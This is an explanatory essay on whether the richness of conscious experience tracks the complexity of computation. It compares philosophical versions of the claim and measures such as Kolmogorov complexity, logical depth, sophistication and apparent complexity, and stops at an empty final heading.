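# Does the richness of experience track the complexity of computation?

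## The claim and its versions

The richness of an experience is the amount of specific detail it contains. Someone walking through a crowded market, who sees, hears and smells many things at once, has a richer experience than someone lying in a dark, quiet room. Philosophers and consciousness scientists have asked what accounts for the difference. Many people who think the mind is a computation are drawn to the answer that a more complex computation brings a richer experience. People have meant quite different things by this claim, and evidence for one version may have no bearing on another.

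### Experience and computation

In *Qualia*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye asks the reader to imagine staring at a bright turquoise patch in a paint shop, and then at a dull brown one. What it is like to see the turquoise differs from what it is like to see the brown. Philosophers call this a difference in phenomenal character. A single quality of this kind, such as the look of turquoise, is a quale (plural qualia). Some writers use "qualia" more narrowly, for properties that are nonphysical, impossible to put into words, and known without any chance of error by whoever has them. Someone can doubt that such properties exist and still accept that turquoise looks different from brown.

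The richness of an experience is how much it contains, and it is part of the experience's phenomenal character, or what it is like to have it. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) interpret richness as the amount of information in a conscious state. Richness differs from intensity, since a bad toothache can take up all of a person's attention without containing much detail.

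For computation, the most important distinction is between an algorithm and the machine that runs it. Sorting a list is a task, which can be specified by pairing every unsorted list with its sorted version. An algorithm is a method for carrying out the task. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort cuts the list into pieces, sorts those and merges them. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, use this pair to show that two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different methods. Different machines can also run the same algorithm, as when a Mac and a Lenovo both run bubble sort.

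Implementation is the relation between an abstract algorithm and the physical system that runs it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The system's physical states must map onto the algorithm's states so that, wherever the algorithm goes from state A to state B, a physical state matching A reliably causes one matching B. This must hold for every transition in the algorithm, including those that never occur. Chalmers includes this condition to answer the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that under a suitable interpretation even his wall implements the word processor WordStar.

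Chalmers also grants that one system implements many computations at once, as a desktop computer runs a text editor, a clock and parts of each program. So anyone who discusses the complexity of a brain's computation has to say which computation they mean.

Functionalists define a mental state by its role. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, pain is the state that results from bodily injury and leads to a desire for relief and cries of "ouch". Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough to have a given experience. Chalmers shows how strong this claim is by comparing minds with stomachs. A stomach implements some computation, but a computer that implemented the same one would digest nothing. Computational functionalists think minds are different, and that anything running the right computation would have one.

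Functionalists disagree about whether experience depends on the task a system performs or the algorithm it uses. If only the task matters, two systems with the same inputs and outputs must have equally rich experiences, however simple or complex their algorithms. If the algorithm matters, their experiences could differ in richness even though they behave identically.

Physicalists hold that everything is physical, and therefore that a world identical to ours in every microphysical detail would contain the same experiences. Dualists hold that experience is something beyond the physical. Much of the dispute concerns what Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, called the explanatory gap. Learning that heat is the motion of molecules explains why heat does what it does, but learning that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres doesn't explain why pain feels the way it does. Levine thought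 that identifying pain with a functional state would leave the same gap, but he did not conclude that physicalism is false.

People on either side of this dispute can believe that complexity and richness are linked. Campero and colleagues point out that even if dualism is true, the right computation might still be enough for consciousness as a matter of natural law. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the question of what consciousness is from the "mapping problem" of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. Whether richness tracks complexity is mostly a mapping problem, although the strongest reading of "tracks" includes a claim about what richness is.

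### Threshold, richness and character

People often run together three claims about complexity and experience.

The threshold claim is that consciousness appears only above some level of complexity. Levine comes close to this when he remarks in passing that only highly organised physical systems exhibit mentality. The claim is about whether a system has any experience at all, so it leaves open whether experience keeps getting richer as complexity increases above the threshold.

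The richness claim is that experience gets richer as computation gets more complex. It doesn't require a minimum level of complexity for experience. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers suggests that a thermostat, which processes about as little information as anything can, might have a maximally simple experience. On that view, experience gets less rich as systems get simpler, but there is no point at which it stops.

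The character claim is that the structure of the algorithm fixes the particular character of an experience, for instance whether a ripe tomato looks red or green. Chalmers defends a version called "organizational invariance". He holds that if each neuron in a brain were replaced with a silicon chip and the pattern of interaction stayed the same, the experiences would stay the same too. Levine describes functionalists who have retreated to a halfway position, on which the right functional organisation is enough to make a system conscious but the physical material determines which qualities it experiences. *A Role for Qualia* suggests a similar view through a comparison with arithmetic. Just as certain sets can play the role of the number 3, a certain physical implementation of a colour plays the role of red in a thinking system.

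The richness claim could be true even if most of the character claim were false. Suppose that two people are functionally identical, but one sees red where the other sees green. The character claim would then be false, but their experiences could still be equally rich, as the richness claim implies. The richness claim also doesn't specify which qualities an experience has. The taste of coffee and the sound of a trumpet may require equally complex processing, in which case a single number for complexity would be the same for both.

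The richness claim depends on the character claim in one respect. If the material of the brain added detail of its own, two systems could run the same algorithm and differ in richness, and the algorithm's complexity could not explain the difference. A strict version of the richness claim therefore requires that the algorithm determine how much detail an experience has, though not necessarily what the detail is like. Even the full character claim would not establish the richness claim, because the algorithm might determine everything about an experience, including its richness, through some feature that has little to do with complexity.

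### What "tracks" can mean

Suppose a woman stands so close to a plain red wall that red fills her view, and then turns round to face a busy street. She is equally awake throughout, but her experience of the street contains far more detail, including cars, faces, shop signs and several kinds of noise. The threshold claim predicts no difference between the two cases, since she is conscious in both. The richness claim's prediction depends on how one reads "tracks".

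On the most modest reading, the claim describes a correlation in humans. Across many people, some measure of the complexity of brain activity will tend to be higher when they look at a street than when they look at a wall. A few people who show the reverse would not refute this, and it implies nothing about bats or computers. The correlation might even have a mundane explanation. For example, people might move their eyes more when looking at a street, and this alone could alter the recording.

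In *The Complex Brain Hypothesis*, Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning that leads researchers to expect such a correlation. In their example, someone who sees that a coin lies heads up has an experience containing at least one bit of information, the amount needed to settle a choice between two possibilities. Richer experiences contain more. Information processing in the brain correlates with the information in experience, so richer experiences should correlate with brain activity of higher entropy, meaning activity that could carry more information. The last step is doubtful, because activity that could carry a lot of information may carry little that the person experiences. Mago and colleagues themselves reject the reverse inference, from high entropy to a rich experience.

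One can also read the claim as an upper bound, so that an experience can contain no more detail than the computation behind it but may contain much less. Chalmers gives a reason to believe this when he argues that any information a person consciously experiences is also represented somewhere in their cognitive processing. For every difference between two colour experiences, he says, there is a corresponding difference in processing. If he is right, the woman's brain must draw at least as many distinctions in front of the street as she experiences there. It does not follow that her brain does less in front of the wall, where it still has to keep her upright, regulate her heartbeat and search a blank surface for edges. The upper bound would still hold if the two computations were equally complex, but it would be false if her experience contained detail with no counterpart in the processing.

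A stronger claim is that a general law holds, so that in any system greater complexity goes with greater richness. Chalmers speculates that "where there is simple information processing, there is simple experience", and that where the processing is complex, so is the experience. He has humans, mice and thermostats in mind. If such a law holds, the computation behind the woman's experience must be more complex when she faces the street. The same must be true of anyone else in her place, and of a mouse or a machine if it has comparable experiences. A single well-established exception would refute the law.

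A defender of the law also has to decide where the complexity lies. The woman's brain runs the same program whether she faces the wall or the street. If complexity belongs to the program, the law wrongly predicts that the two experiences are equally rich. The defender therefore has to locate the complexity in what the program is doing at the time, for example in the states it passes through or the input it is handling.

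The strongest reading identifies richness with complexity of the right kind, as heat is identified with the motion of molecules. This identity predicts the same measurements as a general law with the same measure of complexity, so no recording of the woman's brain could decide between them. If there is only a law, one can coherently describe a creature that runs her computation in front of the street and experiences next to nothing, even if nature never produces one, but the identity makes such a creature impossible. A dualist can therefore accept the law but has to reject the identity. Even the identity covers only the amount of detail, since painting the wall green may change its look completely without changing the complexity.

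An identity implies the general law. The law implies the upper bound and, wherever complexity varies between people or moments, the correlation. None of these implications holds in reverse, and the correlation and the upper bound do not imply each other. For example, the richness of a brain's experience could stay within the bound while the brain's complexity rose and fell for reasons unrelated to experience.

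### Who has held which version

The neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris and his co-workers have defended the "entropic brain hypothesis", a correlation on which richness rises with brain entropy between a lower and an upper limit. Mago and colleagues, including Carhart-Harris, now think complexity is the better index. Chalmers is fairly confident of the upper bound and the character claim, but in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* he calls it "very much an open question" whether all information has an experiential side, as his general law requires. Supporters of integrated information theory more boldly offer a universal procedure for describing the quantity and quality of consciousness in any physical system, though they apply it to causal structure and not to computation as such (*Integrated information theory*, 2026). Hilary Putnam's 1967 functionalism includes an identity claim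 about character, which *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) restates as the claim that the experience of pain is a certain computation. Mahoney's *A formal measure of subjective experience* (2008) comes closest to an identity claim about the amount of experience. It equates that amount with the length of the shortest program that turns a description of an observer's state before an event into a description of the state afterwards. Giulio Ruffini has developed a related theory in which the brain searches for short programs that compress its sensory data. Ji and colleagues assume physicalism and measure the information in the conscious state itself, which need not match the complexity of the process that produced it. Craig DeLancey, also a physicalist, uses complexity mainly to explain why experience seems so mysterious.

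## What makes an algorithm complex

Carhart-Harris's hypothesis is about the entropy of brain activity, while Mahoney's is about the length of a program. People call both "complexity", but a system can score high on one and close to zero on the other. Anyone who thinks that richness tracks complexity therefore has to choose a measure and decide whether to apply it to the program or its states, since a short program can run through states that look very complicated.

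Three strings of a million bits show how several of the measures differ. The first is all ones. The second records tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The third is the first million binary digits of π, which look like coin tosses but follow from a short rule.

### Entropy and program length

The Shannon entropy of a source is the average number of bits it takes to say which of its possible outputs it has produced. If output x has probability p(x), the entropy is

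H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, because its results are easier to guess. A million fair tosses have an entropy of a million bits. A machine that can print only ones has an entropy of zero, and so does a machine that can print only the digits of π, since each has just one possible output.

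Entropy describes the source of a string, whereas Kolmogorov complexity describes the individual string. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues, 2024) draws this contrast. A million tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of a million bits, even if every toss lands heads. Someone who has only the string must guess its source, and the entropy they calculate depends on that guess. If they mistook a million binary digits of π for coin tosses, they would calculate an entropy of a million bits, although the correct value for a machine that computes π is zero.

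The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p. Each program must also encode where it ends. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input.

A program for the string of ones needs only the number of repetitions and an instruction to print 1 that many times. The number one million takes 20 bits to write in binary, so K is at most about 20 bits plus a constant for the instruction. Doubling the length of the string adds one bit to the program. The program for π has a longer constant part, because it contains a rule for calculating digits, but it grows just as slowly.

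The coin tosses almost certainly follow no rule that a shorter program could exploit, so the program has to contain the whole string, and K is about a million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in 2^c has a program at least c bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter.

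The value of K depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant C such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C

for every string x. The proof is simple. Anyone can write an interpreter for V in the language U, and then run the shortest V program on it. The total length is that of the V program plus that of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the worry about choosing a language as often overblown for this reason.

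Ignoring the constant is fair for very long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the quantity of interest. For any thousand-bit string, someone could design a language with a one-letter command that prints it. If two experiences differed in complexity by a few hundred bits, a change of language could reverse which one was more complex.

K is also uncomputable. Suppose some program could calculate K for any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeded a million bits. This program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate K for every string.

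In practice, people estimate K with file compressors such as gzip. If gzip shrinks a file to 1,000 bits, then K is at most 1,000 bits plus the length of a program for unpacking it. The true value could be far lower, because the compressor may miss a pattern. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues note that standard compressors cannot handle output like the digits of π, which therefore look complex although they are simple. One can prove that a string is simple by producing a short program for it, but one can never prove that a long string is complex. A theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that every formal system has a limit L such that nobody can prove within the system that a specific string has K greater than L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

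When a computer can calculate a source's probabilities, K for a typical output is close to the source's entropy (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*). Both measures are highest for coin tosses. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette think a measure of complexity should instead be low for both simple and random objects, and high only for the interesting objects in between.

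### Running time, depth and sophistication

One alternative is to count the steps a program takes. Printing the string of ones takes about a million steps, and so does copying out the coin tosses. The digits of π take longer because the program has to calculate them. Running time thus gives random data a low score, but it gives a high score to a program that counts to a trillion before printing a single 1, even though the program does nothing complicated. The number of steps also varies from one machine to another, and unlike K, it can vary by more than an additive constant. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) therefore fixes one reference machine before comparing running times.

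The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which combines running time with program length. He treats the shortest program for an object as its most plausible explanation, so that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. But a program a few bits longer might run much faster, and Bennett did not want the measure to depend on such accidents. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) therefore defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. He regards those s bits as ad hoc assumptions that any account on which the object arose quickly has to include.

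A program that simply lists the digits of π is fast, but it is compressible by nearly a million bits, so it does not count as an explanation. The programs that count have to calculate the digits. Fast methods for this exist, so π is probably only somewhat deeper than the string of ones. The coin tosses are shallow because the program that lists them is already about as short as possible. Antunes and his co-authors put the depth of random n-bit strings at no more than about n log n steps.

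Depth also obeys what Bennett calls a slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. In his example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient hardly changes the flask's energy but greatly increases its organised complexity, because the bacterium took billions of years to evolve. When the bacterium multiplies to fill the flask, the organised complexity barely changes, because copying an object adds almost nothing to its depth.

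Aaronson and his co-authors object that complicated patterns can form quickly. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule, and intricate moving shapes appear within a few steps. Depth can also be unstable. Antunes and his co-authors prove that there are strings for which allowing a single extra bit of compressibility reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of their length. They constructed these strings for the proof, which doesn't show that ordinary objects behave the same way.

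Sophistication, which goes back to work by Kolmogorov, separates the pattern in a string from its random detail. Bédard (2020) explains it in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* as a description in two parts. The first part specifies a set S of strings that share a pattern, and the second picks out x from the members of S. If S has |S| members, picking one takes log₂|S| bits. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest set that allows a nearly optimal description:

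soph_c(x) = min{K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c}

where c is a small allowance. For the coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of a million bits. That set is very easy to specify, so the sophistication is tiny, and nearly all of the million bits go into the second part. For the string of ones, S can contain that string alone, and its sophistication is at most about K(x), which is also small. The same goes for π.

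All three strings therefore have low sophistication, and strings with high sophistication are surprisingly hard to find. Mathematicians know from an abstract construction that they exist, but cannot point to a specific example. Aaronson and his co-authors add that the output of any short program that makes random choices almost certainly has low sophistication, because the program's typical outputs form a set that is easy to specify. A simple simulation of a physical process will thus hardly ever produce a sophisticated state.

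Depth counts time and sophistication counts bits, but Bédard reports that the two are equivalent once one rescales depth with the busy beaver function. This function gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts. The equivalence is some reason to think that depth and sophistication capture a real property. But the busy beaver function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the result doesn't help us measure that property.

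### Coffee and cream

The apparent complexity of an object x is K(f(x)), the Kolmogorov complexity of a coarse-grained description of x, where the function f smooths away fine random detail. If x is a photograph, f(x) might be a blurred version. Random black and white dots blur into an even grey, which takes very few bits to describe.

Aaronson and his co-authors tested this measure on a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is a square grid of 1s (cream) and 0s (coffee), with all the cream in the top half at the start. At each step, the simulation swaps two neighbouring cells with different contents. They estimated the entropy by compressing the whole grid with gzip and measuring the file size. To estimate apparent complexity, they replaced each cell with the average of the cells around it, sorted the averages into three groups (mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed), and compressed the result.

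The entropy rose steadily as the liquids mixed. Apparent complexity rose while the cream was spreading unevenly through the coffee, then fell as the mixture became uniform. Its peak was much lower than the maximum entropy. On a grid n cells wide, the maximum entropy grew in proportion to n², the number of cells, while the maximum apparent complexity grew in proportion to n.

They also ran a simpler version in which cream particles wander independently and any number can share a cell. Its apparent complexity also rose and fell, although their mathematical analysis implied that it should have stayed low. The expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time t, so n and t are enough to calculate the whole blurred picture. The picture's complexity is therefore at most log₂ n + log₂ t plus a constant.

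They traced the false rise to sorting the cells into three groups. When cream shades gradually into coffee, some row of cells lies on the border between two groups, and tiny fluctuations put some of its cells in one group and some in the other. With seven groups and a correction for border cells, the rise flattened out in the simpler version but remained in the original. The size of a gzip file only sets an upper limit on a state's complexity, so the experiment doesn't prove that the half-mixed cup is complex.

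The table gives each example's score on each measure. Running time here means the time taken by a short program without pointless steps.

| Example | Shannon entropy of the source | Kolmogorov complexity | Running time | Logical depth | Sophistication | Apparent complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million ones | 0 bits | About 20 bits plus a constant | About a million steps | Low | Low | Low |
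| A million coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | About a million steps | Low | Low | Low |
| First million binary digits of π | 0 bits | About 20 bits plus a larger constant | Well over a million steps | Probably somewhat higher | Low | Low |
| Coffee and cream, separate | 0 bits | Low | About one step per cell | Low | Low | Low |
| Coffee and cream, half mixed | Intermediate | Intermediate | Up to the time the simulation takes | Up to the time the simulation takes | Low | High |
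| Coffee and cream, fully mixed | Close to the maximum | Close to the maximum | About one step per cell, if the program lists them | Low | Low | Low |

Only apparent complexity singles out the half-mixed cup, which most people would pick as the most complex thing in the table. This result depends on the smoothing function f, which somebody has to choose. Aaronson and his co-authors ask whether the measure reflects the object or human vision if f removes the details that the human eye barely notices. They answer that averaging over neighbouring cells has a physical basis, because particles interact with their neighbours.

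The worry is more serious for a theory of experience. If researchers smoothed away whatever people fail to notice, and then found that apparent complexity matched the richness of what people see, part of the match would come from their choice of smoothing function. For a fair test, they would need to choose that function without reference to what people experience.

### Program, function, state, run and model

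Choosing what to measure is separate from choosing a measure of complexity. A brain or a computer runs a program, which computes a function. At any moment the system is in some state, and its states over time make up a run. It may also contain a model of the world. The program, function, state, run and model each have their own complexity.

Program length is an unreliable measure of complexity, because a programmer can add a thousand lines that never run without changing what the program does. One way to avoid this problem is to measure the function the program computes instead. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) extends Kolmogorov complexity from strings to functions, so that K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Bubble sort and merge sort compute the same function, so they have the same K(f). Yet to sort a thousand items, bubble sort can need about 500,000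 comparisons, while merge sort needs about 10,000. K(f) is therefore a natural choice for functionalists who think that only the task matters. Those who think the algorithm matters need a measure that distinguishes the two sorting methods, and also distinguishes a giant lookup table from a short calculation that gives the same answers.

When someone turns from a blank wall to a busy street, their momentary state changes, but the program and the function stay the same. In *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (1989), the physicist Wojciech Zurek applied Kolmogorov complexity to single states. He defined the disorder of a physical state as the length of the shortest message that specifies it up to an assumed resolution. That length depends heavily on the resolution. Ji and colleagues describe the state of a brain as a list of numbers, one for each neuron, which could each record whether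 the neuron is firing, how often it fires, or the voltage across its membrane. For a billion neurons, a record of which ones are firing takes at most a billion bits. A record of their voltages to one part in 256 can take eight times as many, and most of the extra bits may be noise.

A state also reveals little about the process that produced it. Two different programs can pass through the same state and produce different results. On Chalmers's account of implementation, what a system computes depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, which a single state doesn't show. Integrated information theory avoids the problem by measuring causal structure, which includes what the system would do from states it is not in.

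A run includes every state of a computation from start to end, so it contains more than a snapshot, but it can look more complex than it is. One of Dingle and colleagues' examples is the logistic map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with μx(1 − x), where μ is a fixed setting. They start from x = 0.1 with μ at 3.8, apply the rule 25 times, and write 1 whenever the result is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The output, 0101011011111011010110111, looks irregular, but a short formula and three short numbers determine all of it. A run of a million steps would take only a few more bits to specify.

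Some measures apply only to runs. Aaronson and his co-authors discuss one called light-cone complexity, which counts how many bits of information a point's past contains about its future. The count is low if hardly anything happens or if everything that happens is random. But it is misleadingly high when a system changes very slowly. If a fully mixed cup swaps one particle at each step, its past predicts its future almost perfectly, so it scores high although it contains only noise.

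Mago and colleagues prefer to measure the model of the world that a brain contains. They start from a two-part description of sensory data D, much like the one that defines sophistication:

L(D) = L(model) + L(D | model)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to specify the model, and L(D | model) is the number needed to specify the data the model fails to predict. On this view, the richness of experience tracks L(model). A brain that treats a noisy signal as meaningless can have a simple model and a large L(D | model), which would explain how a person's brain activity could have high entropy while their experience contained very little.

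This proposal gives noise a low score and concerns content, as a measure of richness should. But people keep most of their model of the world at all times, so someone facing a blank wall still knows what streets look like. Mago and colleagues address this problem by counting the model after the brain has taken in the latest evidence. They also define complexity as the distance between the brain's beliefs before and after the evidence. These two quantities can differ. A woman who wakes in her own bedroom and finds everything where she expected it barely changes her beliefs, though she may still see the room in full detail.

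### How complex a state can become

For a deterministic program, the complexity of the program and its input sets a limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of any state it reaches. Let state(t) be the complete state of the system after t steps. Then

K(state(t)) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + K(t) + constant

This limit holds because we can write a new program that prints state(t). It contains the shortest descriptions of the original program, its input and the number t, plus a fixed piece of code that unpacks the descriptions, runs the original program on the input for t steps, prints the resulting state and halts. Each description marks its own end, so the code can separate them. The length of the new program is the sum on the right-hand side. K(state(t)) is the length of the shortest program that prints the state, so it can't exceed this sum. If the code prints every state along the way, the same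 limit applies to the whole run.

Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits to describe, its input takes 1,000, and it runs for a trillion steps. Writing down the number of steps takes about 40 bits, so the complexity of the final state is at most about 11,040 bits plus a constant, even if the state fills a billion bits of memory and looks like noise. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so a closed deterministic computation can run for a very long time and hardly become more complex by this measure.

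Finzi and colleagues think such results suggest that K leaves something out. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method are both simple to describe, so the resulting enormous network has low Kolmogorov complexity. By that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which they think is plainly wrong. K doesn't measure the computation needed to get from the rules to the skill, because it places no limit on how long the shortest program may run.

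Unlike a closed system, a living brain constantly receives new input, so the term K(input) has to cover everything that has arrived since the start. If some of the brain's activity is random, the random events count as input too. The limit still holds, but it rises as sensory input accumulates, so it may not constrain a brain very much.

The limit also applies only to the complete state, and a part of a system can be more complex than the whole. Consider a list of every possible string of 1,000 bits. A very short program can print the list by counting upwards from zero in binary. Yet most of the strings on it have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. To print a particular one, a program must say where on the list it is, and that takes 1,000 bits. In general,

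K(part) ≤ K(whole) + K(location of the part) + constant

A part can be more complex than the whole only by about the number of bits needed to specify which part it is. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, four numbers of about 10 bits each specify any rectangle, so no rectangle is more complex than the grid by much over 40 bits. An arbitrary scatter of cells can take up to a million bits to specify and may be correspondingly more complex. If experience belongs to only part of a brain, the complexity of the whole brain can be a poor guide to the complexity of that part, particularly if the part is hard to specify.

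Depth behaves differently. Bennett points out that a small fragment of a large system can contain evidence of the system's entire history, as a single DNA molecule does for the evolution of life. Such a fragment can be about as deep as the whole.

### What a suitable measure would have to do

To support the richness claim, a complexity measure should give noise a low score, should not depend on the choice of programming language, and should be possible to estimate from data.

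Shannon entropy and the Kolmogorov complexity of a state both fail on noise, since they are highest for coin tosses. Lempel-Ziv complexity, the computable measure that researchers apply to brain recordings, has the same fault. Running time, depth, sophistication and apparent complexity are all low for coin tosses.

Running time depends most on the choice of language, because changing the machine can change the number of steps by more than a constant, while K varies only by a constant. Depth shares some of running time's dependence, though Bennett designed the significance level to keep depth stable under small changes of machine. Entropy involves no programming language, but it depends on how a system is divided into possible states.

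Sophistication does less well because a small change to the allowance c can make it fall from nearly the full length of the string to almost nothing. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that changing c by a constant is enough to cause instability, and a change of language adds such a constant. A variant called coarse sophistication fixes this by adding c to the score as a penalty. Apparent complexity varies with the language, as K does, and also with the smoothing function.

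Running time is the easiest to estimate because one only has to count steps. Estimating entropy can require an enormous number of samples, and one can estimate K only from above. There is no efficient way to approximate depth or sophistication. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a rough substitute for depth, the time a computer takes to decompress a file. That time depends on the compressor. If the compressor doesn't find the rule that generates the digits of π, the decompression time won't include the work of calculating them. Gzip gives a practical estimate of apparent complexity, which comes closest to passing all three tests if one can justify the smoothing function on independent grounds.

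Finzi and colleagues have proposed a newer measure, epiplexity, that is meant to work without a smoothing function. Among all the probabilistic models that run within a time limit T, let P be the one that gives the shortest two-part description of the data, which is the length of P plus the average number of bits needed to specify the data given P. The epiplexity is the length of P. Coin tosses score close to zero because their best model is a short one that assigns every string the same probability. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also scores close to zero, because no fast method can tell it from coin tosses, even though a short program produces it.

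One can estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. A rough estimate is the area between a network's error curve during training and its final error. A more rigorous method usually ranks datasets in a similar order. But Finzi and colleagues can prove only that, for some data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which grows very slowly.

Epiplexity also depends on the time limit, so the same data can be random for one observer and structured for another with more computing power. A theory of experience would have to specify whose limit counts. The brain's own limit is the obvious candidate, but the same scene could then have different amounts of structure for two brains that differed in speed.

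## What makes an experience rich

To test whether richness tracks complexity, researchers need a measure of richness as well as one of complexity. They can't compress an experience with gzip as they can a file, so they have to specify what they are counting and then infer how much of it there is from what people say and do.

Ji and colleagues describe the detail in a rich experience as specificity, which can be understood as ruling out many alternatives. Someone who glimpses a bird at the edge of a garden may see only that it is a bird. If they watch it through binoculars and see a robin facing left with a worm in its beak, their experience fits far fewer possible scenes.

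### Richness, wakefulness and feeling

The richness of an experience is how much it includes. This differs from its intensity and from its vividness, which is how clear and lifelike it seems. A faint memory of a friend's face that includes his glasses, his beard and the scar on his chin is richer than a vivid flash of white light, which includes almost nothing.

People confuse richness with wakefulness partly because "conscious" has two meanings. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* reports how the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux separate them. In "the patient was still conscious", the word refers to a state of wakefulness, which ranges from coma to full alertness. In "I was not conscious of the red light", it refers to access to a specific piece of information. Richness concerns what a person is conscious of. A person can have a detailed dream while fast asleep,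 and some meditators report being wide awake with almost no content in their experience.

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen criticised the practice of ranking conditions on a single scale from coma to ordinary wakefulness. As the University of Cambridge's *Levels of Consciousness / Visual Bandwidth* explains, they object that REM sleep, sleepwalking and the vegetative state don't fit on this scale, and they recommend placing conditions in a space with many dimensions instead. If they are right, a brain measure that separates coma from wakefulness may not measure richness, because the two conditions differ in many other ways.

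The philosopher Andrew Lee defends the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, he argues that the most prominent objections to it fail and that most theories of consciousness imply it, although whether it is true depends on which theory is correct. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are "more conscious" than others. The richness claim does not depend on this debate. One experience could be richer than another, just as one letter can be longer than another without being more of a letter, even if both experiences were equally conscious.

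Pleasantness is also separate from richness, since a very pleasant experience can be simple, like the warmth of a bath. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, distinguish perceptual richness, the level of detail in which an animal consciously perceives its surroundings, from the richness of its pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Feelings can also differ in detail, since one animal may respond to many small changes in its body while another responds only to large ones.

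Birch and colleagues divide visual richness into bandwidth (how much an animal sees at once), acuity (how many small differences it can notice) and categorisation power (how well it sorts what it sees into kinds). An animal could do well on one of these and badly on another. They also decline to add up richness across the senses. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed experiences of sight, and Birch and colleagues don't think either species has the richer perception overall. This is a problem for a general law linking complexity and richness. If complexity is a single number, the law needs a single number for richness too, which requires some way to combine richness of smell with richness of sight.

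### Richness in bits

Bits are one possible common unit. Ji and colleagues measure richness with the same quantities that apply to sources and strings. They define the richness of a kind of experience X, such as seeing a face, as its entropy H(X), and the richness of a single experience x as its Kolmogorov complexity K(x).

They treat ineffability, the difficulty of putting an experience into words, as a loss of information. If Y is a person's report of X, the ineffability of X is

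H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the report provides about the experience. Suppose someone sees one of eight equally likely colours, four of them warm and four cool, and reports only "warm" or "cool". The experience has a richness of three bits. The report provides one of them, and the other two are ineffable. If the person says "a colour" every time, all three bits are ineffable. For a single experience x and report y, the ineffability is K(x|y). Since K(x|y) is always finite, a long enough report could in principle describe any experience completely.

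If X covers everything the woman might see, H(X) describes the whole range of her possible experiences, so it stays the same when she turns from a red wall to a busy street. Only K(x) can assign different amounts of richness to the wall and the street. Ji and colleagues also give a practical reason for using K, since calculating H requires the probability of each possible brain state, which nobody knows.

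One of their examples is colour. A computer can specify a colour with three eight-bit numbers, for red, green and blue, so the complexity of a colour is at most 24 bits plus a constant. They think the experience of red contains much more, because most people find red warm and aggressive and associate it with many other things. Whether they are right depends on whether these associations are part of the experience. Someone who sees a red bus for a tenth of a second might call the colour warm if asked, but warmth may not have been part of what they saw.

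Noise is another problem, because K is highest for random data. Viewers can hardly tell one frame of television static from another, so their experience may contain little more than a general flicker. K(x) is therefore a sensible measure of richness only if x describes the viewer's experience rather than the image on the screen. Ji and colleagues represent an experience as a list of numbers that specifies one point in a space of possible experiences. They deliberately leave open how the state of a brain determines those numbers. Researchers can therefore use their measure to count the detail in an experience once they have a complete description of it, but not to find that description.

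### From brain state to words

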